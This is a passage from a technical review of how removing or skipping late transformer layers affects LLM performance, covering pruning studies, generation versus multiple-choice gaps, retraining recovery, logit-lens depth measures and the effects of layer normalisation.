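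Song and colleagues found nothing comparable near the top of a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model. The most damaging head removals lowered the score by about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. The comparison isn't quite fair, because layer 30 is the second-to-last layer of that model. But when the models wrote out their reasoning, both this version and the original Llama were most sensitive to losing early and middle layers. Their general conclusion that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers therefore rests mostly on results from Qwen3-8B.

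### Small changes across a large vocabulary

He and colleagues removed either eight attention sublayers or eight MLP sublayers from Mistral-7B, without retraining.

| | Intact | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLP sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tests, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Five generation tests, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| MMLU (choosing an option) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
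| GSM8K (writing a solution) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (writing a short factual answer) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Without the eight MLP sublayers, the model could still answer many exam questions but couldn't solve any school maths problems. The NQ-Open scores show that difficulty isn't the only reason. NQ-Open asks for facts with short answers, yet removing attention sublayers lowered the model's score by a quarter, the same proportion as on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. If these sublayers had mainly supported reasoning, the maths score should have fallen more.

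He and colleagues chose the sublayers by estimated importance, not depth, so this is evidence about writing in general and not about late layers. They made the same two cuts in E5-Mistral, a version of the model trained for text search. Removing MLP sublayers lowered its score by only 2.1 points, while removing attention sublayers lowered it by 5.5. In generation, removing MLP sublayers did more damage. MLP sublayers apparently matter more for writing than for comparing texts, which is consistent with the prediction neurons that Lad and colleagues found in them.

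Part of the explanation for the gap is mathematical. Suppose that a cut changes the logits by amounts Δz. If the changes are small, the KL divergence between the intact and damaged predictions is approximately

Var(Δz) / (2T²)

where the variance gives each token a weight equal to its original probability. T is the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax and is normally 1. Adding the same amount to every logit has no variance and changes nothing. What matters is how unevenly the logits of the likely tokens move.

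For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens and let the logits of the leading two change places.

| | Intact | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 20, 19, 18 | 19, 20, 18 |
| Probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |

The two lists of logits have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the similarity of the probabilities is only 0.65, and greedy decoding now picks a different token. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.37, fairly close to the exact value of 0.42.

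He and colleagues describe this as the softmax amplifying the error. The effect is partly due to how they measure similarity. Adding 80 to every logit in the example would bring the cosine similarity even closer to 1 without changing the probabilities. Two models can therefore have very similar logits and still generate different words.

Choosing among options avoids most of this problem. In He and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts, the option letters usually weren't among the model's most probable next tokens, and their relative likelihoods changed little after layers were removed.

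Generation repeats the risk at every token. He and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a copy with eight attention sublayers removed. The outputs were much more alike at the first generated token than at later ones, by which point the two models were also continuing different texts. Suppose a damaged model has a 99% chance of choosing an acceptable token each time and never recovers from a bad one. It will complete a three-token answer 97% of the time but a 150-token solution only 22% of the time. Real models sometimes recover, so this exaggerates the effect. But a long solution can fail even if the damage to each prediction is slight and the model has lost no reasoning ability.

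In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B still solved an easy word problem with four attention or four MLP sublayers removed. With eight removed, it began a plausible sentence and then produced strings of digits or repeated phrases.

### Answers still within reach

An answer that the model fails to write may still rank close to the top. Wen and colleagues measured how close, but they zeroed half of the model's individual weights instead of removing layers, so their results can't show what late layers do.

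The intact Qwen3-8B answered some questions about a passage correctly both when picking from options and when writing the answer. With layers removed, it could still pick the right option but no longer write the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already got wrong.

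Sampling also shows that the model still gave the right answers a reasonable probability after the weights were zeroed. On a smaller set of questions, zeroing them lowered the accuracy of greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers for each question, the share of questions with at least one right answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This isn't a usable way of answering questions, since someone has to know which of the ten answers is right.

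Adding one worked example to the prompt also closed much of the gap between the damaged model and the intact one. The gap shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 points to 1 in Arabic. An example on another subject can't supply the missing answer, but it can show the expected length and form. Much of the damage therefore seems to have affected how the model worded its answers.

In a third format, the prompt lists the options but the model has to write its answer. Wen and colleagues expressed each loss as a share of the accuracy that could be lost in that format. The average was 0.21 for open generation, 0.10 when the model wrote its answer with the options in view, and 0.05 when it only had to choose. Listing the options roughly halved the loss, which suggests that the model could often write the answer when it had text to copy.

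Smaller models didn't always behave this way. In Qwen3 models below 8 billion weights, recognition suffered at least as much as generation, so the answers seem to have been lost, not just ranked lower. But size can't be the only factor, because the small Phi-3-mini had a wide gap between recognition and generation.

If removing layers did the same kind of damage, the removed layers could well have been decoders. The answer would still be in the network, and the model should be able to produce it with a little help with the wording.

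### Sums that fail at the first token

Shrestha and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that removing layers does more than this. They gave models 200 sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and looked only at the first token of the answer. They restricted the possible outputs to the digits 0 to 9, so the test is closer to a ten-option multiple-choice question than to writing.

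Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered the accuracy and the probability of the right digit. Removing these same layers also tended to do the most harm on GSM8K, so some of the failures there must come from bad arithmetic. In one solution, a model with a missing layer wrote fluently, used the right method and correctly found that a farmer had 32 chickens laying six eggs a day, but it calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

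Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B lose arithmetic ability when different layers are removed. In Llama, the layers whose removal harms arithmetic are around the middle of the stack, below most of the layers that people usually prune. In Qwen, removing deeper layers caused frequent mistakes in simple calculations. The Qwen results are therefore more direct evidence against the claim that the upper half of the network mainly decodes. The Llama results count against that claim only if the layers needed for arithmetic extend above the midpoint. The late-computation account fits Qwen but not Llama.

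Repetitive text follows another pattern. Shrestha and colleagues counted repeated four-word sequences and found that early and late layers are the ones that keep text stable. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) also reports that models with layers removed get stuck in loops and correct themselves less when they try to reason at length. It found that removing even a few layers can wipe out the benefit of longer reasoning while scores on knowledge tests hold up. But loops don't explain the failures in arithmetic, because Shrestha and colleagues found that the text was mostly still good where Qwen and Llama failed most sharply at mathematics and code. Removing layer 24 of Mistral-7B had the opposite effect, making the model ramble after a valid answer without lowering its score.

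Removing a layer can also cause failures in code that aren't about wording. Qwen-2.5-7B made many more mistakes in matching brackets without layer 23 of its 28 layers. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to keep track of which brackets are open. That is information about the state of the program, although the mistake shows up in the choice of a single token.

### What retraining restores

The linear repairs described earlier suggest that a missing converter should be fairly easy to replace. Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from their models, then gave them a good chance to relearn mathematics by training all the remaining weights on nearly 54,000 solutions that the intact models had written for GSM8K training problems.

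| | Intact | After the cut | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral-7B scored 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact. These are large deficits for models trained on the same kind of problem as those in the test.

The models can relearn more than these results suggest. Shrestha and colleagues made a cut of the same size, also chosen by cosine similarity, then trained the models with the lighter QLoRA method on answers to about 90,000 varied prompts. Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.1% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B reached about 18%. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised Mistral-7B's score to 28.5%. The training that seemed most favourable was therefore not the best for two of the three models. Training on one narrow set of problems may be a poor way to repair a damaged network.

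The first-token sums also remained difficult. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three models to 29%, and fine-tuning on the intact models' answers only partly restored it. Llama did best, recovering to about 50%, compared with 60% originally. For Minitron, the half-depth version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 58% to 13% despite very long retraining, barely above guessing among ten digits. Minitron's developers report stronger results after additional training on mathematics and code, so recovery may be possible despite the missing layers.

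The same study allows a more direct test of the decoding hypothesis. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers in two ways, starting from the top of the stack or choosing those with the lowest Block Influence, and retrained both versions on the same varied prompts. If the top layers are especially important for producing answers, the two versions should differ more in generation than in recognition. The table gives the share of the intact model's performance that each version retained.

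| | Recognition, top layers removed | Recognition, lowest influence removed | Generation, top layers removed | Generation, lowest influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.5% | 90.3% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83.4% | 85.9% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 82.1% | 47.9% | 42.1% |

In Llama and Gemma, the two cuts harmed recognition almost equally, but removing the top layers harmed generation much more. Mistral did not show this effect. Much of the difference in Llama comes from summaries, which kept only 3% of their original score after the top layers were removed and 75% after the other cut. Mathematics kept 63% and 76%, respectively. Because removing the top layers damaged summaries more than mathematics, it seems to remove a component for writing rather than the ability to reason.

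This is only moderate evidence that the final layers act as a decoder. Block Influence often selects late layers as well, so the comparison is between two fairly similar regions rather than between early and late layers. Llama's summary scores also varied greatly with the retraining data. Even after the Block Influence cut, they fell to about 7% when Shrestha and colleagues retrained the model on the answers supplied with the varied prompts instead of its own answers.

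### Redundant for one purpose

All these studies treat some layers as more dispensable than others, but which ones depends on what the experimenter wants to keep. The Qwen3-8B result of Kim and colleagues is one example. It came from a larger study in which they used seven search methods to remove seven or nine layers from three models with 8 billion weights. They ran each method twice with different calibration, meaning the goal and texts used to judge which layers can go. One calibration protected word prediction on web pages, and the other protected the choice of answers to common-sense questions.

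Searches meant to protect word prediction mostly removed consecutive layers from the middle and later parts of the network, while those meant to protect the choice of answers removed layers scattered through the stack. The broad decoding hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite. If the upper half mainly turned representations into words, a search that protects word prediction should keep those layers, and one that protects the choice of answers should remove them first.

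The narrow hypothesis isn't affected, because a search can remove many late layers while keeping the last few. Kim and colleagues also changed the goal and the texts together, so either could have caused the difference. They used only 64 text samples for each calibration, which makes the exact choice of layers uncertain.

The calibration goal affected multiple-choice scores much less than text prediction. With seven layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B by the simplest method, calibrating for word prediction gave a HellaSwag accuracy of 62.1% and an average perplexity of 21 on three sets of text. Calibrating for choosing answers gave an accuracy of 63.6% and an average perplexity of 166. HellaSwag accuracy therefore doesn't simply track how well a model predicts ordinary text, which weakens one defence of the decoding hypothesis against the results of Gromov and colleagues.

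### Why results on HellaSwag disagree

HellaSwag has produced apparently contradictory evidence about late layers.

| | Model | What they removed | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | A growing block of similar layers | Falls at once |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One middle or late layer | Almost unchanged |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 layers | From 79% to 58–64% |
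| Hinostroza and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 22% of layers, chosen on HellaSwag training questions | From 79% to above 75% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how many layers each experiment removes. A one-point loss is easy to overlook when layers are removed one at a time, but if every layer removed lowers the score by a point, scores will fall from the start as larger blocks are removed.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, grouped neighbouring layers in pairs and tested removing every combination of up to six pairs in three models, and up to four in another. Except for a few critical pairs, mostly near the bottom of the model, removing two nearby pairs together raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. The extra loss shrank as the pairs got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers.

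Suppose that removing any one of eight neighbouring layers lowers a model's score by one point, and that each pair removed together lowers it by an extra half point. Removing all eight, which form 28 pairs, lowers the score by 8 + 14 = 22 points. Each layer would look dispensable in a test like Song and colleagues', yet removing the whole block is very damaging. A block is a particularly bad choice because it contains the largest possible number of close neighbours. Su and colleagues found that removing the best block of eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B gave 34% higher perplexity than removing the best combination of eight. With twelve layers removed, the perplexity was 190% higher. They measured this on Wikipedia text, but there is no obvious reason why HellaSwag should be different.

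Removing neighbouring layers together still did extra damage when each missing layer was replaced with its average contribution. Losing a constant that later layers rely on therefore can't fully explain the damage. Neighbouring layers seem to partly compensate for each other's removal, which they can't do when they are removed together.

Repairing the model changes the result again. When Su and colleagues fitted a linear map in place of each missing run of layers, as *ReplaceMe* does, one map could compensate for much of the extra damage within a run. Removing a single block of consecutive layers then became the best choice, or close to it, in most cases. Block removal is therefore reasonable for someone who plans to repair the model, but without a repair it exaggerates how much each layer matters.

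The remaining disagreement is between Kim and colleagues and Hinostroza and colleagues, who both tested Llama-3-8B. When Kim and colleagues removed seven layers, none of their searches left the model with more than 65% on HellaSwag, which is over ten points below the result of Hinostroza and colleagues. The score therefore depends heavily on which layers are removed, even when the model, the test and the number of layers are the same. The immediate fall that Gromov and colleagues observed shows that performance on HellaSwag depends on something in the block they removed, but it doesn't show that the task needs late layers in general.

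## Skipping late layers for the current word and for later words

The experiments so far mostly remove a layer at every position in the text at once, which combines two ways the layer can affect a prediction. The layer adds information to the residual stream at the current position, which feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, and at earlier positions, which attention in the layers above can read. If a layer only turns a finished representation into the next word, it should matter through the direct route and hardly at all through later attention. Csordás and colleagues measured the two effects separately.

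### Following the effect of one skipped layer

They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran a text through the intact model and recorded what every layer added to the stream. Then they ran it again without layer s and compared. If c(l) is what a later layer l adds in the intact model, and c′(l) is what it adds when layer s is missing, the relative change is

‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

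or the length of the difference divided by the length of the original contribution. If layer 50 normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 3) after the skip, the relative change is 0.2. A value of zero means that layer 50 did exactly what it would have done anyway.

The change in output is measured as the length of the difference between the two lists of next-token probabilities. It is zero when the lists agree and about 1.41 when each run is certain of a different token. For both measures, the reported value is the largest over all positions and prompts. Most of the results come from ten random GSM8K problems.

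Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half barely changed what later layers added, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. Late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

This fits poorly with the late-computation account, because if late layers carried out a calculation in several steps, skipping one layer should disturb the next.

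Independence also helps to explain why removing one late layer does little damage but removing many together does a lot. In the earlier example, 12 late layers each add 0.25 to the right token's logit lead over its closest rival. If those two are the only tokens, the loss is log(1 + e^(−lead)), which is 0.049 with all 12 layers, 0.062 with one missing and 0.693 with none left. Removing one layer adds 0.013 to the loss, so the increases from 12 separate removals total 0.16. Removing all 12 together adds 0.64, even though no layer in this example uses another's output. Independence can't fully explain the extra damage, though, because Su and colleagues found that it fades as the removed layers get farther apart. Neighbouring layers must interact to some extent.

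### Skipping a layer only in the past

In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text, skipped layer s at that position and all earlier positions, and kept the layer at later positions. They measured the effect only at the later positions, which the skip could influence only through attention.

| | Skipping a first-half layer | Skipping a second-half layer |
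|---|---|---|
| What later layers add, at any position | Changes a lot | Changes little |
| Predictions, including the current one | Change a lot | Change about as much |
| What later layers add, at later positions only | Changes a lot | Barely changes, except for a few layers at the very top |
| Predictions at later positions only | Change a lot | Change much less |

A layer's influence on later positions drops sharply near the middle of the model. Some decline towards the top is inevitable, because fewer layers remain to use a layer's output, but this alone would make the influence fade smoothly. Layer 41 still has 39 layers above it that could use its output, almost as many as layer 39 has.

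If late layers mattered little because their updates are small, skipping one should have little effect on the current token as well as on later ones. The weak-update account therefore has trouble explaining why the effect on the current token is larger. The decoding account predicts this difference better than any rival account. It also implies that late layers are needed for predicting text, regardless of how skipping them affects MMLU scores.

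Late layers could still calculate something for the current token alone, but the weak links between them suggest that any such calculation is short.

### What a maximum over ten problems can show

Keeping the largest value makes the "equally important" half of this result less secure than the other half. In the best cases that Lad and colleagues reported, deleting a layer left 95% of the top predictions unchanged. Even then, if the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 predictions changes is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. A layer that matters on one token in twenty can therefore look as important as one that matters on all of them. "Equally important" here describes the worst case, and the average effect may still be small.

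For later positions, however, reporting the largest effect rather than the average strengthens the evidence that most late layers matter little, because even the largest effect was not substantial for those layers. Ten school maths problems could still miss a rare use of them.

The test also uses the same fixed text in both runs, so it doesn't capture how generated tokens affect later ones. When a model writes its own text, skipping a late layer can produce one wrong word that badly damages what follows, even if later positions use nothing else from that layer. Late layers can therefore have almost no influence on later positions in this test, yet deleting them can ruin a long solution.

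Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion weights and a weaker one in Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, the layers before about layer 40 of 64 hardly build on what earlier positions computed, and then a single layer transfers most of it at once. Its late layers still influence later positions less, but the change comes higher up than in Llama. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) adapts the test to protein models, including ones that fill in masked positions instead of reading from left to right. In ESM2, one of the masked models, the layers with little influence on other positions also produce outputs very similar to one another.

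### Reading the prompt without the late layers

If later tokens hardly use what late layers write at earlier positions, a model should be able to skip those layers for the earlier tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested something close to this by freezing the vectors of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer, so that every layer above read the same vectors. On 194 questions about capital cities, three 32-layer models did about as well as usual when the freeze began halfway up. They also replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came in the lower two thirds of the network and "Rome" if it came in the top third.

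Single-digit sums complicate this. The freeze did little harm to Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, when it began at layer 16 of 32. But replacing the real vectors with random ones did harm unless it was done in about the top tenth of the layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. For arithmetic, then, the late layers still need information from the earlier tokens, which pure decoding wouldn't require, but the middle layers' output at those tokens is enough. Mistral-7B was a different kind of exception, because when it had to find answers in a passage, it matched its usual score only if the freeze began at layer 30.

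*POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to speed up models. It skips roughly the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the last, and runs the full network for that token and every token the model generates. The skipped layers still compute the prompt's keys and values, the vectors that attention reads, but from the residual stream at the point where skipping begins. The table compares this with using Men and colleagues' method to remove a quarter of the layers for every token, both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retraining.

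| | Intact | Late layers skipped for the prompt | Layers removed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 67.4 | 65.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.5 | 78.3 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K | 79.7 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 68.3 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several documents) | 55.7 | 53.5 | 3.8 |

The two cuts don't remove exactly the same layers, but the difference on GSM8K is too large for that to matter much. A model doesn't need its late layers while it processes a maths problem, as long as it has them when it writes the solution. The result is less informative about calculation, because the model works out its solution at positions where it still has every layer.

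In further tests on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, skipping the first third of the layers for the prompt, instead of the late layers, reduced GSM8K accuracy from 81.5% to 0.15%. Extending the late-layer skip to the last prompt token, where the model chooses its first word, lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 80.2% to 77.3% but lowered the HotpotQA score from 63.1 to 11.5. This is probably because a HotpotQA answer is short and may depend on its first word, while a maths solution can start in many ways.

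The skipped layers still need keys and values for the prompt, however. When He, Fu and colleagues left these out, GSM8K accuracy fell to 2%, though some of that drop may come from forcing attention onto the few positions that remained. There is also a limit to how many layers the prompt can skip. When it skipped half of them, GSM8K accuracy was still 78.5%, but the HotpotQA score had dropped to 34.7.

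Average scores can also hide a loss. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) uses a fitted linear map to predict the input of each late layer for most prompt tokens. In early tests, its models sometimes retrieved a number from a long document with only the last digit wrong. The average error was nearly the same for all kinds of token, but the damage was concentrated in a small share of tokens, including numbers, names and identifiers that the model had to copy exactly. So late layers write something that later tokens use, at least for copying.

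Some of this loss comes from a mismatch rather than missing information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was mainly in the keys, and half of it was in their scale. On Qwen3-8B, the linear map scored about 50 points higher at retrieving such strings than He, Fu and colleagues' method of passing on the lower layer's vector unchanged. Much of what late layers write about the prompt must therefore be a simple function of what a lower layer already holds. *SwiftKV* (2024) uses this to compute the late layers' keys and values from one earlier layer, and Johnston and Smith report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a similar design from the start.

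### A change halfway up

Several other measurements of Llama 3.1 70B change at about the depth where layers stop influencing later positions. The length of a layer's contribution relative to the residual stream is fairly steady in the first half of the model and then drops sharply, most of all for attention, partly because the stream grows.

The direction of the layers' contributions also changes with depth. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it is added to. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests that it erases what is already there, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens it. They note that this measure can be misleading when a layer erases one feature while writing another. The values are mostly positive in the earliest layers, then largely negative until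 the middle of the model, where they turn positive. Predictions read with the logit lens begin to approach the model's final predictions at the same depth.

The last few layers break the pattern because their contributions grow again relative to the residual stream, and some of them affect later positions too. A long phase of small adjustments followed by a few large ones fits the narrow decoding hypothesis, but that hypothesis doesn't predict the effect on later positions.

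Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated these measurements on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The start of the second phase depends heavily on the measure. In the 64-layer base model, the cosine similarity turns positive about 70% of the way up, but the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum only after 90%. Either the layers between these depths do much more than refine a prediction, or the lens can't decode the information in them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are unstable. For one small model, the change in the KL measure comes 75% of the way up on HellaSwag, 89% on contest mathematics and 7% on GSM8K.

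### Harder problems and deeper layers

The late-computation account predicts that harder problems use more of the network. To test this, Csordás and colleagues summarised the influence of all layers in a depth score:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. Suppose only layers 10, 40 and 70 have any effect. If the effects are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 25. If a harder problem shifts them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it rises to 37. They used 20 problems for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of complex maths problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. The score didn't rise with difficulty on either.

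This result is weaker evidence against computation in late layers than it appears, because the score measures only effects on later positions. It excludes any computation those layers do for the current token, which is where they are active.

Another of their tests avoids this limitation. They replaced one token's vector at one depth with an average vector, erasing the information it held, and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network and very little after that. If the model worked through the problem in steps, the numbers for the last step should have mattered at greater depth than those for the first. In Qwen 3 models, the numbers mattered for more layers, but again those for later steps did not matter at greater depth than those for earlier steps. These observations come from individual examples.

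Hu and colleagues compared tasks ranging from HellaSwag to AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and found that models didn't consistently use more of their depth on harder tasks. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning didn't use more of their depth than ordinary ones either. Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better reasoning to the longer text they write. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports results that fit that explanation. Without written reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 45.5% of the MATH problems in the group with the fewest steps and 15.4% in the group with the most. With written reasoning, it solved between 82% and 88% in every group. If the model could use more layers for longer calculations, its scores without written reasoning should have fallen less.

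Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that averages over many tokens can hide differences, and that earlier studies defined difficulty too loosely. Each of their prompts is a family story with 2 to 10 steps that stops just before a one-word answer such as "grandson". In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right relation appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. The results modestly support the late-computation account, because the extra layers used for long stories are in the part of the network where that account predicts them.

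In all their models, family relations became readable about two thirds of the way up. Near the end, the probability of the words for those relations usually fell again and the distribution spread out. Phi-4-Reasoning's top token was correct for up to 50% of the ten-step stories at a middle layer but only 10% at the last, where it was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model was predicting a different format. The last layers had replaced the answer with a prediction of how such a text continues, so they were working on wording in a sense, but not faithfully converting the answer into words.

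When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the use of depth became clearer, with answers to longer stories emerging in later layers. But the models lost their general ability to predict text. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept that ability, but answers to longer stories no longer emerged later. Perhaps a network can use its late layers for reasoning only if it no longer needs them for ordinary language. Csordás and colleagues saw little change after fine-tuning a Llama model on arithmetic, and the apparent increase in its use of depth affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

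Evidence from newer reasoning models points towards more activity in late layers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens whose lens prediction comes close to the final one only in about the last 15% of layers. They tested GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on contest mathematics and graduate-level science. Responses with a larger share of these tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69. However, they computed each correlation from five groups of responses, and averaging within groups makes correlations look stronger.

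It isn't clear that the measure captures reasoning. Words such as "and" settle early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late, so a response with more calculation and less filler would score higher whatever the late layers do. On one contest, applying the measure to the first 50 tokens picked good responses as well as applying it to the whole text, which is odd for a measure of effort on a long problem. A late change in the lens's prediction could also be the conversion itself. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that features related to reasoning separate most clearly in the last part of the network. But in those layers the features are associated more with words that organise an argument than with words about its subject, so choosing the wording might also explain that result.

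### The same computation in smaller steps

If extra layers made new kinds of computation possible, a deep model should compute things that a shallow one doesn't. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 48-layer 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

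Some of this pattern would appear in any case, because both networks start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one, so they should match at the first and last layers. Even the best-matching layers may not be very similar, and the result rests on a single pair of models. Depth does help, since across 132 base models it predicted benchmark scores even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width.

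In a stretched network, the second phase would grow with the model, and Hu and colleagues found that it takes up a roughly constant share of the layers. But Sun and colleagues found a distinct final stage that is one layer long in Pythia models of every size. Both findings can be right if the late layers consist of a series of small, largely independent adjustments that gets longer in deeper networks, followed by a short final stage of fixed length.

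## Changing the training to see whether late layers start to matter

Most of the experiments so far damaged a model that was already trained. They can show that removing its late layers does little harm, but not whether different training would have made those layers matter more. The weak-update account predicts that it could, because on that account removal does little harm as a result of pre-layer normalisation, which designers can change.

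### Why late layers change the stream so little

With pre-normalisation, a sublayer F updates the stream like this:

y = x + F(LN(x))

LN divides x by σ, the standard deviation of its entries. F therefore gets an input of the same size however long the stream is, and its output doesn't grow in step with the stream. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, work out the derivative, which describes how a small change in x changes y. It is approximately

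I + J/σ

where the identity matrix I passes the change through unaltered and J describes F's response to its normalised input. When σ is 10, the response is a tenth as strong as when σ is 1. As the stream grows, the derivative approaches the identity.

The layer still responds to its input, but its response is small compared with what is already in the stream. If the content of the stream changes by 1%, the normalised copy also changes by about 1%, whatever σ is.

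Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, estimate how fast σ grows. Adding an output with standard deviation s gives the stream a new variance of

σ² + s² + ρσs

where ρ reflects any correlation between the output and the stream. Because of the normalisation, s depends on the weights but not on σ. With the constants set to 1 and the smallest term dropped, each layer multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/σ. Over L layers, Sun and colleagues conclude, the variance grows at least in proportion to L and at most exponentially.

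The paper's proof that deep layers approach the identity uses the exponential case, where the terms J/σ shrink so quickly that their combined effect stays below a fixed limit no matter how many layers the network has.

But the exponential bound comes from treating σ as constant. With a starting variance of 1, the variance then doubles at every layer and reaches about 2 billion after 31 layers. If σ grows, as the formula requires, the variance reaches only about 250 and there is no fixed limit on what the later layers can do together, so the argument supports a gradual weakening better than a collapse.

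Experiments with depth also suggest that adding layers can keep improving a model even after individual layers have become less effective. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* reports that layers are less effective in deeper models, but in *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512.

### Equally good models with opposite weak points

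An older design, post-layer normalisation, rescales the stream itself:

y = LN(x + F(x))

Suppose the stream and a layer's output both have length 1 and are at right angles. Their sum has length √2, and the rescaling divides it by √2 to bring it back to 1. Every later layer shrinks the earlier contributions by the same factor, so after ten more layers a contribution is 1/32 of its original size. This design favours late layers, much as pre-normalisation favours early ones.

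Li and colleagues trained two 12-layer models with 130 million weights that differed only in that one was pre-normalised and the other post-normalised. The two predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 26.8 and 27.0 respectively. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both, removed one layer at a time and scored them on ARC-Easy. In the pre-normalised model, removing most of the layers after the first made almost no difference. In the post-normalised model, the first eight layers were dispensable and the last three were critical.

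Late layers are therefore not dispensable in every model that predicts words. The number of layers above a removed layer can't explain the reversal, because the first layer has 11 layers above it in both models. The propagation account needs the further assumption that post-normalisation shrinks errors as they pass through later layers. The decoding hypothesis doesn't predict the reversal either, because both models must output a distribution over words.

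The models are very small, though. A pre-normalised model with 250 million weights scored only 40% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%, so one half that size has little accuracy to lose.

BERT-Large, which is also post-normalised, shows the same pattern when finding answers in a passage. Removing an early layer did much less harm than removing a deeper one, and removing layer 2 or 3 even helped slightly. Sajjad and colleagues found the reverse in a smaller BERT, but they removed several layers together and then fine-tuned the model. Their result shows which layers are hard to replace, and these may not be the layers a finished model depends on most.

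### Scaling down the inputs of late layers

LayerNorm Scaling, which divides normalised inputs by √l, lowered perplexity at every size that Sun and colleagues tried.

| Weights | Training tokens | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.0 | 15.7 |

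A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, improved from a loss of 2.69 to 2.50.

Part of LayerNorm Scaling's gain may come from comparing it with a weak baseline. Starting some of the weights at smaller values, a common alternative, gave 60–70% of the improvement by itself in the two smallest models. In a 1-billion-weight model that already used a method of this kind, replacing it with LayerNorm Scaling still lowered the loss from 2.96 to 2.85.

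The removal curves matter more than the lower loss, which doesn't show that the late layers are responsible for the improvement. Sun and colleagues plot these curves only for the 130-million-weight model. Most layers after the first could be removed with little damage when the model was trained without the scaling. The scaling spread the damage more evenly across the layers, and removing deep layers lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy distinctly more.

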